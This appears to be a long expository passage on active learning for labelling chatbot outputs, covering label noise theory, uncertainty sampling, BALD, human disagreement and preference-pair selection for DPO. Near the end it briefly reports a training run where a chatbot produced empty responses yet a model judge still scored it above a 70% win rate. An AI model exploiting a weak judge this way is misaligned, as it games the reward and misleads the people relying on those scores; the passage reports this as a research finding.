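Most problems lie between perfectly clean labels and unlimited noise. Theorists describe them by the best-in-class error β, the error rate of the best rule in the model family. β is high if the family is too simple, and disagreement among people raises it for any family. When a share pᵢ of people call an answer harmful, any fixed label for that answer will differ from a random person's judgment at least min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ) of the time. If people agree on 80% of the log and split 70/30 on the rest, β is at least 6% for every classifier.

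Careless errors raise β further. If the best rule has an error rate of 5% and annotators reverse one label in ten at random, β becomes 14%. Taking the majority of three votes for each label lowers β to about 7.5% but triples the price per label.

The number of labels needed also depends on the size of the model family, measured by its VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of items that the family's rules can label in every possible combination, and it is 1 for cut-offs and 2 for bands. The error bound in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* implies that random sampling needs on the order of dβ/ε² labels when ε is small. For active learning, *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) extends an earlier bound by Kääriäinen to prove that some problems require at least on the order of dβ²/ε² labels.

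To see where the extra β comes from, suppose most of the log is obvious and the errors all come from answers that divide people almost evenly. The best rule is wrong on nearly half of those answers, so they make up about 2β of the log. A random design uses about that share of its labels on them, while an active learner can use nearly all of its labels there. If β is 5%, about one random label in ten is useful, so active learning needs about a tenth as many labels.

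### Disagreement between candidate rules

The lower bound left open whether any algorithm could reach dβ²/ε² for every model family. Earlier general guarantees for active learning multiplied this term by a further factor, such as the disagreement coefficient θ. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) gives the standard definition, which has three steps:

1. Take all the rules in the family that differ from the best one on at most a share r of the log.
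2. Find the share of the log on which at least two of these rules give different labels.
3. Divide this share by r. The coefficient is the largest value of the ratio for any r above ε.

The coefficient measures disagreement between candidate rules, not between people. A disagreement-based learner would query an answer that everybody agrees is harmful if the labels collected so far leave candidate rules that classify it differently. It would skip an answer that divides people evenly if every remaining candidate gives it the same label.

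If the rules are cut-offs, those within r of the best one lie up to a share r of the log away from it on either side. They disagree on a share 2r of the log, so θ is 2. If the rules are bands and the best rule calls nothing harmful, every band that holds up to a share r of the log is within r of the best rule. Together these bands cover the whole log, so the ratio is 1/r and θ can reach 1/ε, or 100 when ε is 1%.

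The older bound quoted in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) has the coefficient θ in its leading term, so it guarantees large savings over random sampling only when θ is small. Active learning's advantage is a factor of about 1/β, so when β is 5%, a θ of 20 cancels it.

### Hanneke's theorem

Hanneke and colleagues (2025) removed this factor in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*. They proved that for every model family, the leading term of the optimal number of queries is smaller than random sampling's by a factor proportional to β. They describe their strategy as adaptively isolating the regions where the variance lies. The result applies to the best possible learner on the hardest problems with a given β, so it doesn't guarantee that uncertainty sampling will do as well.

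For a given β, the saving is the same factor however strict the target. Ignoring constants, it is 1/β, or 20 when β is 5% and 3.3 when β is 30%. The leading term dominates when ε is small enough, but at realistic targets the lower-order terms can be just as important. They must be at least as large as the number of labels needed for the noise-free problem, which for bands is on the order of 1/ε. The table shows the effect for bands with a target excess error of 1%. The last column adds the noise-free label counts, 1/ε for active learning and d/ε for random sampling, and all constants are set to one.

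| β | Random, leading term | Active, leading term | Ratio | Ratio with noise-free costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 8 |
| 30% | 6,000 | 1,800 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With clean labels, the active learner uses most of its queries to find the band, and the theorem's leading term doesn't count those queries. If the team accepts an excess error of 5%, the ratio for a β of 5% falls to about 3.6. With noisy labels, the lower-order terms hardly matter, but the saving is small even without them.

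### What uncertainty sampling saves in practice

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, found a similar pattern for the rule teams use in practice. They studied logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features and converts the total to a probability P. As with an exam question, the Fisher information of a label is proportional to P(1 − P), which is ¼ for an item on the classifier's boundary.

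Uncertainty sampling always asks about items near the boundary, while random sampling gets the average value of P(1 − P). If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, this average lies between half the classifier's error rate and the whole of it. Dividing ¼ by these two limits gives the saving:

1/(4 × error) to 1/(2 × error)

At an error rate of 5%, random sampling therefore needs 5 to 10 times as many labels. At 10% it needs 2.5 to 5 times as many, and at 30% at most 1.7 times as many. The upper limit is 1/(2 × error rate), which matches the example of the log with mostly obvious items.

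These figures apply when the number of labels is very large. In one simulation, Mussmann and Liang drew items from two overlapping clusters, one for each label. When the clusters were so close that even the best rule would be wrong 21% of the time, uncertainty sampling saved less than 10% of the labels. When they were far enough apart to lower that error rate to 1.1%, it needed about 200 labels to match 1,000 random ones. The formula predicts that random sampling would eventually need at least 23 times as many labels in the second case, so the fivefold difference here is well short of the limit.

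Mussmann and Liang then tested 21 real datasets, starting with 100 random labels and adding up to 900 more. The saving rose with the inverse of the final error rate, and it was at least threefold whenever that error was below 10%. They report the strength of this relationship as 0.789 but call it both R² and the Pearson correlation. If it is the correlation, R² is only about 0.62. The rank correlation, which depends less on a few extreme datasets, was 0.67. They had removed 11 datasets on which logistic regression barely beat always guessing the most common label. The results therefore describe tasks that a simple classifier can learn, and they may be too optimistic for a vague question such as "Is this harmful?".

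### More features than labels

Low error isn't enough for uncertainty sampling to help if the classifier has more features than labels. Mussmann and Liang used only datasets with fewer than 100 features, with 1,000 labels for each. In *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2023) prove that when the features far outnumber the labels, uncertainty sampling with logistic regression can do worse than random sampling, even if the labels contain no noise.

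The proof also covers a learner that knows the ideal boundary and queries the items closest to it. This learner did even worse in experiments, so poor early guesses about the boundary don't explain the result. Suppose one feature determines whether an answer is harmful and 999 others are irrelevant. Near the boundary, the relevant feature is almost zero, so the irrelevant ones account for nearly all the differences between the labelled answers. A classifier trained on these answers gives the irrelevant features too much weight. Randomly chosen answers are typically further from the boundary, where the relevant feature is further from zero.

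Țifrea and colleagues tested this on 15 datasets with more than 100 features each. To imitate noise-free labels, they removed the items that a linear classifier trained on all the data misclassified. They started with six random labels and tried every budget up to a quarter of the number of features (or 3,000 labels for the largest dataset). On most datasets, random sampling was more likely to outperform uncertainty sampling over a broad range of budgets. They also compared the largest gains and losses from uncertainty sampling over 100 random starts, and on nine datasets the typical gain was smaller than the typical loss.

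Uncertainty sampling usually overtook random sampling as the budget grew. It also did better with a larger random starting set, or when the quarter or half of the items closest to the ideal boundary were deleted. But a real team doesn't know that boundary, and excluding the items closest to the estimated one didn't help. Even with some random queries mixed in, uncertainty sampling did worse than random sampling at a large share of the budgets.

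The chatbot team could run into this problem early. If its classifier represents each answer as a list of 1,000 numbers, the first 250 labels fall within the range that Țifrea and colleagues tested, while 10,000 labels would be well outside it. The team therefore has good reason to start with a substantial random sample.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Large comparisons of active learning rules have contradicted one another for years. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) report that some of these comparisons recommend uncertainty sampling, some prefer other rules, and several find no rule that consistently beats random sampling. They suspect that the experimental settings are responsible, so they ran 4.6 million combinations of dataset, classifier, batch size, starting set and selection rule, using 92 datasets. Even different software implementations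 of the same rule gave surprisingly different results. The researchers treated the stored labels as correct and did not vary label noise. An earlier comparison that did vary it found that noise significantly affected performance, but that no rule was more robust to it than the others.

*probly* (2026), which introduces a software library for measuring uncertainty, also compares methods on two tabular datasets. Each run began with labels for 1,000 randomly chosen items and added 1,000 more labels in each of ten rounds. No method beat an ordinary neural network with margin sampling, which picks the items whose two most likely labels have the closest probabilities. Most of the more elaborate methods did not beat the same network trained on randomly chosen items.

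On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ensembles of several networks beat a single network that used margin sampling. But ensembles trained on randomly chosen items matched that single network, so most of the ensembles' advantage came from being better classifiers. A team may therefore gain as much from improving its model as from choosing which items to label, and improving the model requires no extra human judgments.

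The budget also affects the comparison. In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), the choice of rule mattered most at medium budgets on one tabular dataset, and most of the informed rules performed similarly at larger budgets. On some image data, the methods stayed close together at most budgets. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of active learning in ecology, lists three conditions under which random sampling can match or beat it: very few starting labels, large batches, and new data that differ from the training data. A team using human annotators often faces the first two, because it starts with little data and sends out questions in bulk.

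Uncertainty sampling can work well when people don't supply the labels. *Active learning for photonic crystals* (2026) used it to train a model that predicts a physical property of patterned materials. The model needed an average of 935 labelled examples to match the accuracy that random sampling reached with 2,500. The result fits the theory, since the right answers don't depend on anyone's opinion, but it comes from a single dataset.

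### Checking the likely saving with a pilot

A team can use Mussmann and Liang's formula to estimate the saving before it commits its budget. The chatbot team might buy labels for 2,000 randomly chosen items, train a classifier on half and test it on the other half. If the measured error rate is 12%, with a standard error of about one percentage point, the formula predicts that querying uncertain items would cut the number of further labels needed by a factor of about two to four. The saving should grow as more labels improve the classifier, although the formula can exaggerate it at ordinary budgets.

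The team needs the 1,000 random test labels, a tenth of the budget, in any case to measure the classifier's accuracy on the whole log. If the pilot error is 25%, the predicted saving is at most half the labels. The team may then prefer to keep sampling at random, since it can also use random labels to estimate the chatbot's harm rate.

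## Telling a model's ignorance from human disagreement

A classifier with 25% error in a pilot may have seen too few labels, or people may disagree about so many answers that no classifier could match their votes much better. More labels help only in the first case, because disagreement raises the best-in-class error, the lowest error any classifier in the class can reach.

The same ambiguity affects uncertainty sampling on single items. Suppose the chatbot team trains its classifier on individual votes, and the classifier gives two answers a 50% chance of being called harmful. One is a dark joke, and annotators split evenly on hundreds of similar jokes in the training data. The other gives advice about a drug that appears nowhere in the training data. The 50% is an accurate prediction for the joke but a guess for the drug advice, and uncertainty sampling ranks the two equally. As labels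 accumulate, the classifier becomes confident about answers on which people agree, but the jokes stay at 50%, so a growing share of new labels goes to them.

Extra queries on contested items help estimate an average, but a classifier that already predicts how people split gains little from another vote. Gruber and colleagues therefore consider standard uncertainty sampling unsuitable for tasks on which people genuinely disagree.

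### Splitting the uncertainty in two

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) proposed a score that separates a model's ignorance from human disagreement. Computing it requires many models compatible with the labels so far, each weighted by its probability given those labels. A team can approximate this with an ensemble of networks trained from different random starts.

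The score measures uncertainty by entropy. For a yes-or-no label with predicted probability p, the entropy in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 at 50%, 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%. Write y for the next vote on item x, D for the labels collected so far, and θ for a model drawn from the collection. The entropy of the models' average prediction then has two parts:

H[y | x, D] = E[ H[y | x, θ] ] + I(y; θ | x, D)

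The first part is the expected entropy, the average of the individual models' entropies. It is the uncertainty that would remain if the team knew which model was right, so it estimates human disagreement. The second part is the mutual information, which is how much one vote is expected to reveal about which model is right. It estimates the model's ignorance. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025) calls the first part "aleatoric" and the second "epistemic".

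Houlsby and colleagues' method, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), selects the item with the highest mutual information to ask about. The disagreement in the name is between models, not people.

| Predictions in the ensemble | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half say 99%, half say 1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Half say 70%, half say 30% | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
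| All say 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling cannot distinguish the first three items. On the first, every model considers either vote equally likely, so votes cannot show which model is better. On the second, the models that gave "harmful" a 99% chance become 99 times as credible as the rest after a single "harmful" vote. Votes on the third can also reduce ignorance, but more slowly because the item is contested. Reaching the same odds takes a lead of six votes, which requires about 15 votes on average.

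The formula also saves computation. Directly calculating how much the models would learn from each possible vote requires updating them for every possible answer to every item, which comes to 800,000 updates for the chatbot log. Calculating the mutual information requires only the current models' predictions.

BALD scores each item separately, so it overvalues similar items when a team sends out questions in bulk. If the second item in the table had a near-copy, each would score 0.92 bits, but together they could provide only 0.98 bits, because the first vote would give most of the information that the second would. *BatchBALD* (2019) therefore scores the whole batch jointly. According to *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), BALD also doesn't account for which items the model will have to judge. It may use votes on a kind of answer that rarely occurs, simply because the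 models disagree about it.

The expected entropy also doesn't separate careless mistakes from ambiguity or differences in outlook, because all three make votes unpredictable.

### When all the models are wrong together

Mutual information measures how much the models differ, not how accurate they are. If every model predicts a 1% chance that an answer will be called harmful, mutual information is zero, even if people are evenly split on that answer or unanimously find it harmful. Models trained on the same labels tend to share gaps. If no labelled answer contains a new slang term for self-harm, the whole ensemble may confidently treat the term as harmless, and neither BALD nor uncertainty sampling will select answers containing it for labelling.

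Agreement on 50% can also be misleading. If every network in an ensemble starts by predicting 50% for everything, the mutual information is zero on every item, even though the ensemble has not learned anything yet. A shared 50% is evidence that human judges are split only if the models could have reached different predictions.

The simplest protection against confident errors is to keep labelling some randomly chosen answers. If the ensemble confidently misjudges 1% of the log, a random sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one of those errors. A vote that contradicts a confident prediction may be a slip, so the team should ask a second person before concluding that the ensemble is wrong.

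### A test on hate speech and toxicity

Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023) ran an early controlled test of these ideas in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?* They simulated querying by drawing votes at random from datasets in which several people had already labelled each item. The classifier predicted the share of annotators who would choose each point on a five-point scale. They scored its predictions by Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero when the two match.

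Three of the tasks used about 17,000 social media comments with three to six votes each. Annotators had rated whether a comment was respectful, whether it dehumanized people and whether it called for genocide. The fourth task used 20,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages with ten toxicity votes each, and the fifth used the same comments with five votes each.

Instead of an ensemble, Baumler and colleagues used a separate model that predicts how much people will disagree. Their rule works as follows:

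1. Collect several votes on each of a small random set of items, and train a model to predict the entropy of people's votes from the text.
2. Train the classifier on all the votes so far, treating each vote as a separate example.
3. Find the items with the largest gap, in either direction, between the classifier's entropy and the predicted entropy of people's votes.
4. Ask one more person about each of those items, and repeat.

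If the classifier is unsure about a comment on which people would agree, one vote should be enough to correct it. If it is confident about a comment that would divide people, it may take several votes to lower its confidence. The rule leaves a comment alone when the classifier's uncertainty matches people's, whether both are high or both are low.

The table shows how many votes the older methods needed to match the new rule, as a multiple of the votes the new rule used. "Over" means that a method had not matched the new rule by the end of its run, so the figure is a lower limit. Each method had two versions, one that collected a single vote per query and one that collected all the available votes on an item at once.

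| Task | Chance that two annotators disagree | Random, single | Random, all | Uncertainty, single | Uncertainty, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanize | 69% | 1.80 | 2.05 | over 2.32 | over 7.60 |
| Respect | 52% | 1.25 | 1.44 | over 1.47 | 3.52 |
| Genocide | 37% | over 1.25 | over 4.20 | over 1.28 | over 2.80 |
| Toxicity, ten votes | 52% | over 1.20 | 1.46 | over 1.32 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity, five votes | 52% | over 1.25 | over 4.18 | over 1.36 | 0.90 |

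On "dehumanize", the new rule needed 566 votes and random sampling needed 1,022. Uncertainty sampling had not matched their performance after about 1,300 votes when it requested single votes, or after about 4,300 when it requested all the votes on each item. The new rule's 566 votes include 300 for training the disagreement model, so it chose only 266 of them adaptively.

The evidence on "genocide", where people disagree least, is less clear. According to the main text, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling there, but according to the appendix, random sampling reached the same divergence with fewer votes. The "respect" data provided a better test of the effect of disagreement. With the full training set, random sampling beat uncertainty sampling. When Baumler and colleagues kept only the comments on which all annotators agreed, uncertainty sampling won in the version that collects all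 votes on a comment at once. In the single-vote version, it led early on, but the final difference was not significant.

The level of disagreement alone does not predict which method will work best. Two annotators disagree about equally often on respect and on toxicity, yet uncertainty sampling did badly on respect and better than any other method on toxicity. Baumler and colleagues suggest that the large number of votes per toxicity comment explains the difference. But cutting the votes per comment from ten to five increased uncertainty sampling's advantage over the new rule from 3% to 10%, although the new rule did relatively better with three votes.

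How disagreement is spread across comments may matter more. Most toxicity votes fell on two of the five points, while the respect votes used all five. When annotators choose between only two answers, two annotators differ at most half the time, even on an evenly split item. The 52% disagreement rate for toxicity therefore suggests that nearly every comment was contested to a similar degree. If so, there would be no small group of contested comments for uncertainty sampling to select repeatedly.

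The new rule is a reasonable choice when a team doesn't know how its disagreement is distributed, but its average gain is smaller than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports at least 24% fewer votes. That figure seems to come from a comparison with the best competing method on each task, which needed 1.23 times as many votes on average. This is a reduction of 19%, and most of it comes from "dehumanize". Baumler and colleagues also used the disagreement sample size that had worked best in their experiments, and a new project would have to guess that size. They didn't compare the rule with BALD.

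The rule can catch a mistake that BALD misses. If people split evenly over whether an answer is harmful, but every model gives it a 1% chance of being called harmful, BALD's score is zero. The gap between the two entropies is 0.92 bits, provided the disagreement model predicts that split. The rule also misses some mistakes, because it compares amounts of uncertainty and not the predictions themselves. If a classifier is 99% sure an answer is safe and 99% of people would call it harmful, the two entropies are equal, so the rule doesn't send the answer to human judges.

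Small samples of votes also understate disagreement. On an evenly split item, the entropy of three votes averages 0.69 bits instead of 1, and that of five votes averages 0.83 bits. A disagreement model trained on three votes per item will therefore make a classifier that correctly predicts an even split look too uncertain, and the rule will request unnecessary votes. In the toxicity experiments, five votes on each of 40 comments were generally enough to train the disagreement model.

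### Another vote or another item

After collecting one vote on an answer, the team can collect a second or move on to a new answer. On the toxicity data, Baumler and colleagues' rule began mostly with new comments on which it predicted agreement. In the second half of the process, about two-thirds of its queries were repeat votes, mostly on comments where it predicted disagreement. This pattern makes sense for learning label distributions, but the rule did worse than uncertainty sampling on this data, so the pattern doesn't show that the repeat votes helped.

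The random designs give more direct evidence. On "dehumanize" and "respect", collecting all the votes on each comment took about 15% more votes than collecting one at a time. A classifier can learn how people split from single votes if similar items split people in similar ways. For example, one vote on each of 100 dark jokes shows roughly how such jokes divide people, and it covers more jokes than 100 votes on one joke. The votes should stay separate in training, though, because training on majority labels instead lowered the classifier's performance on label distributions by 6% with random sampling and 14% with uncertainty sampling.

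Labeling new items can be more useful than relabeling old ones, even when many annotators are unreliable. *Learning From Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) trains a classifier on the raw labels, estimates each annotator's reliability from how often their labels match its predictions, then weights the labels by reliability and trains it again. Older methods can't estimate reliability when each item has only one label, because they need labels from different people for the same item.

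For a fixed total number of labels, their upper bound on the classifier's excess error is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β)

Here r is the number of labels per item, and β is the average probability that the weighted labels assign to the wrong answer. Raising r lowers β but leaves fewer items to train on, which the factor √r reflects. Going from one label to three raises the bound by about 23% if annotators are 90% accurate, but lowers it by about 25% if they are 70% accurate. The two effects balance near 82.5% accuracy, above which the bound is lower with one label than with three.

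In experiments, collecting one label per image worked best even when the labels were much less accurate. Khetan and colleagues simulated a crowd labelling photographs in ten categories, in which only one annotator in five was reliable and the rest guessed, so labels were right 28% of the time on average. Their method still had the lowest error with one label per photograph, whereas a standard method did better with five than with one. Their method also did best with one label per image on real annotations of everyday scenes.

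These results assume that each item has one true label, that an annotator's errors don't depend on the item, and that new items are free. If writing a realistic test conversation costs $20 and each vote costs $5, $10,000 buys 400 conversations with one vote each or about 285 with three. Collecting three votes instead of one then reduces the number of conversations by less than a third, rather than by the two-thirds it would if conversations were free, so repeat votes become more attractive.

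The assumption of one true label also affects how many people to hire. Long records from each annotator are useful when annotators differ in skill, and Khetan and colleagues' method needs them to judge reliability. If people's preferences differ, a large pool of raters is useful. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proves an error bound for this case. With a fixed group of raters, some error remains however many examples each person labels, and the bound is lowest when every example comes from a different rater.

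Testing a classifier can require more ratings per item than training it. Pandita and colleagues simulated comparisons between a good model and a worse one to find the fewest ratings needed to tell them apart reliably. On toxicity data, comparing majority labels took 2,500 ratings, one per comment. Comparing label distributions took only 1,000 ratings, but with 120 per comment, so the test set had about eight comments. Eight were enough because the simulation added the same proportion of noise to the worse model's answers on every item. A real classifier tends to fail on particular kinds of item, and eight comments would miss most of them.

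That simulation also treated every rating as independent. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) instead resampled real raters together with their ratings of other items. On the toxicity data, this raised the number of ratings needed to compare majority labels from 500 to 2,500, because a harsh rater is harsh on every comment in a batch. One rating per comment was still the best design for that comparison.

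A team that varies the number of votes per item should base the number on the expected gain from another vote, not on uncertainty alone. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* tested both approaches on emotion labels for conversations. Simple uncertainty rules gave no consistent improvement over spreading votes evenly, and some made predictions worse. A model that forecast the gain from each extra vote beat an even spread at all five budgets on two datasets, but it did worse on the third, where the features it used barely predicted which items needed more votes.

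Second votes on a random sample can also help the team interpret its pilot error. On a yes-or-no question, two people disagree about item i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Half the rate of disagreement is therefore the squared error that would remain even with perfect predictions.

Suppose the classifier's mean squared error on the random test answers is 0.18. The team buys second votes on 500 of those answers for $2,500 and finds that the pairs differ 30% of the time. Human disagreement then accounts for about 0.15 of the error, and better training can remove at most 0.03. If the pairs differed only 10% of the time, the classifier's own mistakes would account for 0.13, and more labels or a better model could help a lot. This check works even if a whole ensemble is wrong in the same way, because it relies on people's votes rather than on differences between models, but it can't detect errors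 that the annotators share.

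## Collecting preference labels for language models

Both kinds of uncertainty are large when people compare chatbot responses. Two people typically prefer the same response in only 60% to 75% of pairs, according to *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024). Suppose the chatbot team wants to use its 10,000 judgments to improve the chatbot rather than measure it. Studies conflict on whether a program should choose the pairs. Some report that this reduces the number of judgments needed by a third or more, and others find that random pairs work just as well. In most of these studies, the labels came from other models, not people.

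### From a prompt to a trained chatbot

Collecting and using preference labels takes four steps:

1. Take a prompt from a collection, such as past user requests.
2. Generate two or more responses, with the chatbot itself or with several models.
3. Pick two of the responses and ask an annotator which is better.
4. Train on the labels.

The last step has two common forms. The team can train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot's responses score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, it computes the margin

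m = β [ log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ]

Here π is the probability that the chatbot gives to a response, π₀ is its probability before this training, and β is a constant. Training minimises −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). This makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. β log(π/π₀), called the implicit reward, works like a reward model's score.

A program can choose the prompts, the two responses, and whether a person or a model judge compares them. It can select pairs from a fixed pool or work online, where the updated chatbot generates new responses for each round. Either way, the team usually sends out many pairs at once before retraining.

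### The near-tie problem

As with essays, a comparison of two responses gives the most information about the difference in their scores, Δ, when the scores are equal. But in that case either response is equally likely to win the vote, and choosing the wrong one does almost no harm. The last column of the table shows the average gain in quality from using the response that wins one vote instead of picking at random. This gain is Δ(P − ½), where P is the probability under the Bradley-Terry model that the better response wins.

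| Score difference Δ | Chance that the better response wins | Information, as a share of the maximum | Gain from one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | nearly 100% | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73% | 79% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 18% | 1.36 |

A vote on a near tie is therefore useful only for what it shows about other pairs. When one response is longer and the other more accurate, the vote helps show how people weigh length against accuracy, but a vote between two almost identical responses shows nothing. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." make a useless pair, while "positive" and "Neutral" make an informative one.

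The information column also depends on the Bradley-Terry model being right, and that model represents two equally good responses the same way as a pair that divides annotators by taste.

Near ties are less useful for DPO. At the start of training, m is zero for every pair, so each label pushes the model equally hard towards the response the judge chose. The average push towards the better response is then proportional to P − (1 − P), which is 5% of its maximum when Δ is 0.1 and 91% when Δ is 3. A rule that selects good pairs for training a reward model may therefore select poor ones for DPO.

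Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make the case for near ties. Their goal is to predict the preferred response in every pair, and their simpler rule asks about the pair with the highest value of

D − |estimated Δ|

where D is the margin of error of the estimate. Suppose the program estimates one difference as 2 ± 1.5 and another as 0.2 ± 0.5. A rule that looks only at the margin of error would ask about the first pair, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule gives the pairs −0.5 and 0.3 and asks about the second.

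They prove that this can save many labels. In their example, there are d pairs, and a label on one gives no information about the others. The score difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. A rule based on the margin of error spreads its queries almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, this is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. But half of the 200 labels go to the near tie, where a mistake loses only 0.1 in score, compared with 1 on any other pair, so the saving matters only to a team that needs every pair right.

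### Savings on stored human labels

Researchers can test a selection rule without hiring anyone by hiding the labels in an existing dataset and revealing those that the rule asks for. Melo and colleagues did this with BAL-PM, which scores each pair by

U + βH

The first term, U, is the mutual information that BALD uses, estimated from an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. The second, H, measures how far apart the selected prompts are in the language model's internal representation. (The weight β is unrelated to the β in DPO.) The program updates H after every pick to avoid filling a batch with similar prompts, but it updates U only when the labels arrive.

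The main dataset had 92,858 pairs of Reddit post summaries labeled with human preferences. BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on new Reddit pairs, and 68% fewer on news articles, which the training data did not include. BALD alone did no better than random selection on Reddit, as Gleave and Irving had found earlier, but it helped somewhat on the news articles.

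The reason seems to be that BALD repeated prompts. The pool had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so each appeared in between six and seven pairs on average. When the ensemble's predictions for a prompt were uncertain, BALD tended to pick several of its pairs at once, and only about 70% of the prompts in its batches were distinct. BAL-PM's batches contained almost no repeated prompts until it had used most of the pool's prompts.

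Random selection repeats prompts too. If all prompts had equally many pairs, 8,000 random pairs would cover only about 6,300 prompts. A fixed design could avoid this by using every prompt once before repeating any, but Melo and colleagues did not include one in their main comparisons. They found that both parts of their score contributed, so model uncertainty probably adds something beyond variety.

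Zhao and Jun also used stored human labels, from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They trained a linear reward model on features from a frozen two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, collected labels in batches of 50, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. The model predicted held-out preferences more accurately when their rule chose the comparisons to label than when they were chosen at random or by four other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up.

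This is a limited test of their argument about near ties, because in their theory a near tie is settled by asking about it many times, and the dataset has only one label for each pair. In a second test, each trained reward model chose the best of eight responses for each of 1,000 prompts. Zhao and Jun's rule did better on average, but some confidence intervals included zero, and the raters were two other reward models.

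A result from simulated control tasks, rather than language models, is less encouraging. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use synthetic labels that always favour the better of two attempts. With stored labels from crowd workers, no method predicted preferences well, and none did better with active selection than with random selection.

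### Fresh responses labelled by models

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a selection rule for online DPO. The rule first picks the prompts on which the chatbot's responses are least predictable. It then picks the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implicit reward, which avoids near ties. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using about 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The labels came from three reward models and from GPT-5 models.

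They measured the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained chatbot's response to the original's, and the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. On harmlessness, they tested 12 combinations of judge and chatbot, with three runs each. Selection had the higher average win rate in six combinations, and random choice did in the other six. The table shows half of the 12 combinations.

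| Judge | Chatbot | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 points | +0.1 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 97% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 74% | 73% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 69% | 65% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
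| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |

The large benchmark losses come from runs in which training broke the chatbot. For Gemma-2B with the Beaver judge, the average and spread suggest that one of the three runs lost about 30 points and the others almost nothing. Selection prevented these collapses. Oh and colleagues describe this benefit mainly for Gemma-2B, but their results show the same pattern for Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa, the weakest judge. With the two stronger judges in the table, Skywork and GPT-5-mini, no runs collapsed, and selection helped little or lowered scores.

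In one example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500, yet the win rate was above 70%. Human annotators would probably have noticed failures like this.

Oh and colleagues also report that selection lengthened each cycle of querying and updating from 9 seconds to 181, or 20.2 times as long. This is a strong objection when a model supplies the labels for a fraction of a cent, but it matters less when people supply them. If a graphics processor costs $4 an hour, the extra three minutes cost about 20 cents, far less than one $5 judgment.

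In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they generated responses with 30 models from 12 families. An ensemble predicted each response's quality and estimated the uncertainty of each prediction, a selection rule picked two responses, and a large language model judged them. The researchers used the labelled pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter chatbot with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement in points out of 100, averaged over four benchmarks for the chatbot and measured on one benchmark for the reward model.

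| How the rule picks two responses | Chatbot (DPO) | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Two that are probably among the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| The pair whose outcome is most uncertain | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| One probably good, one probably bad | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| The largest plausible difference in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| One from a large model, one from a small model, no judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |

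Rules that selected for large differences did best overall. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, they produced better chatbots than random selection did with all 60,000. The reduction in labels was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match the full dataset. Rules that paired two strong responses did worse than random selection on both measures. The most uncertain pairs were bad for DPO and about as good as random pairs for the reward model, which is consistent with the near-tie calculation.

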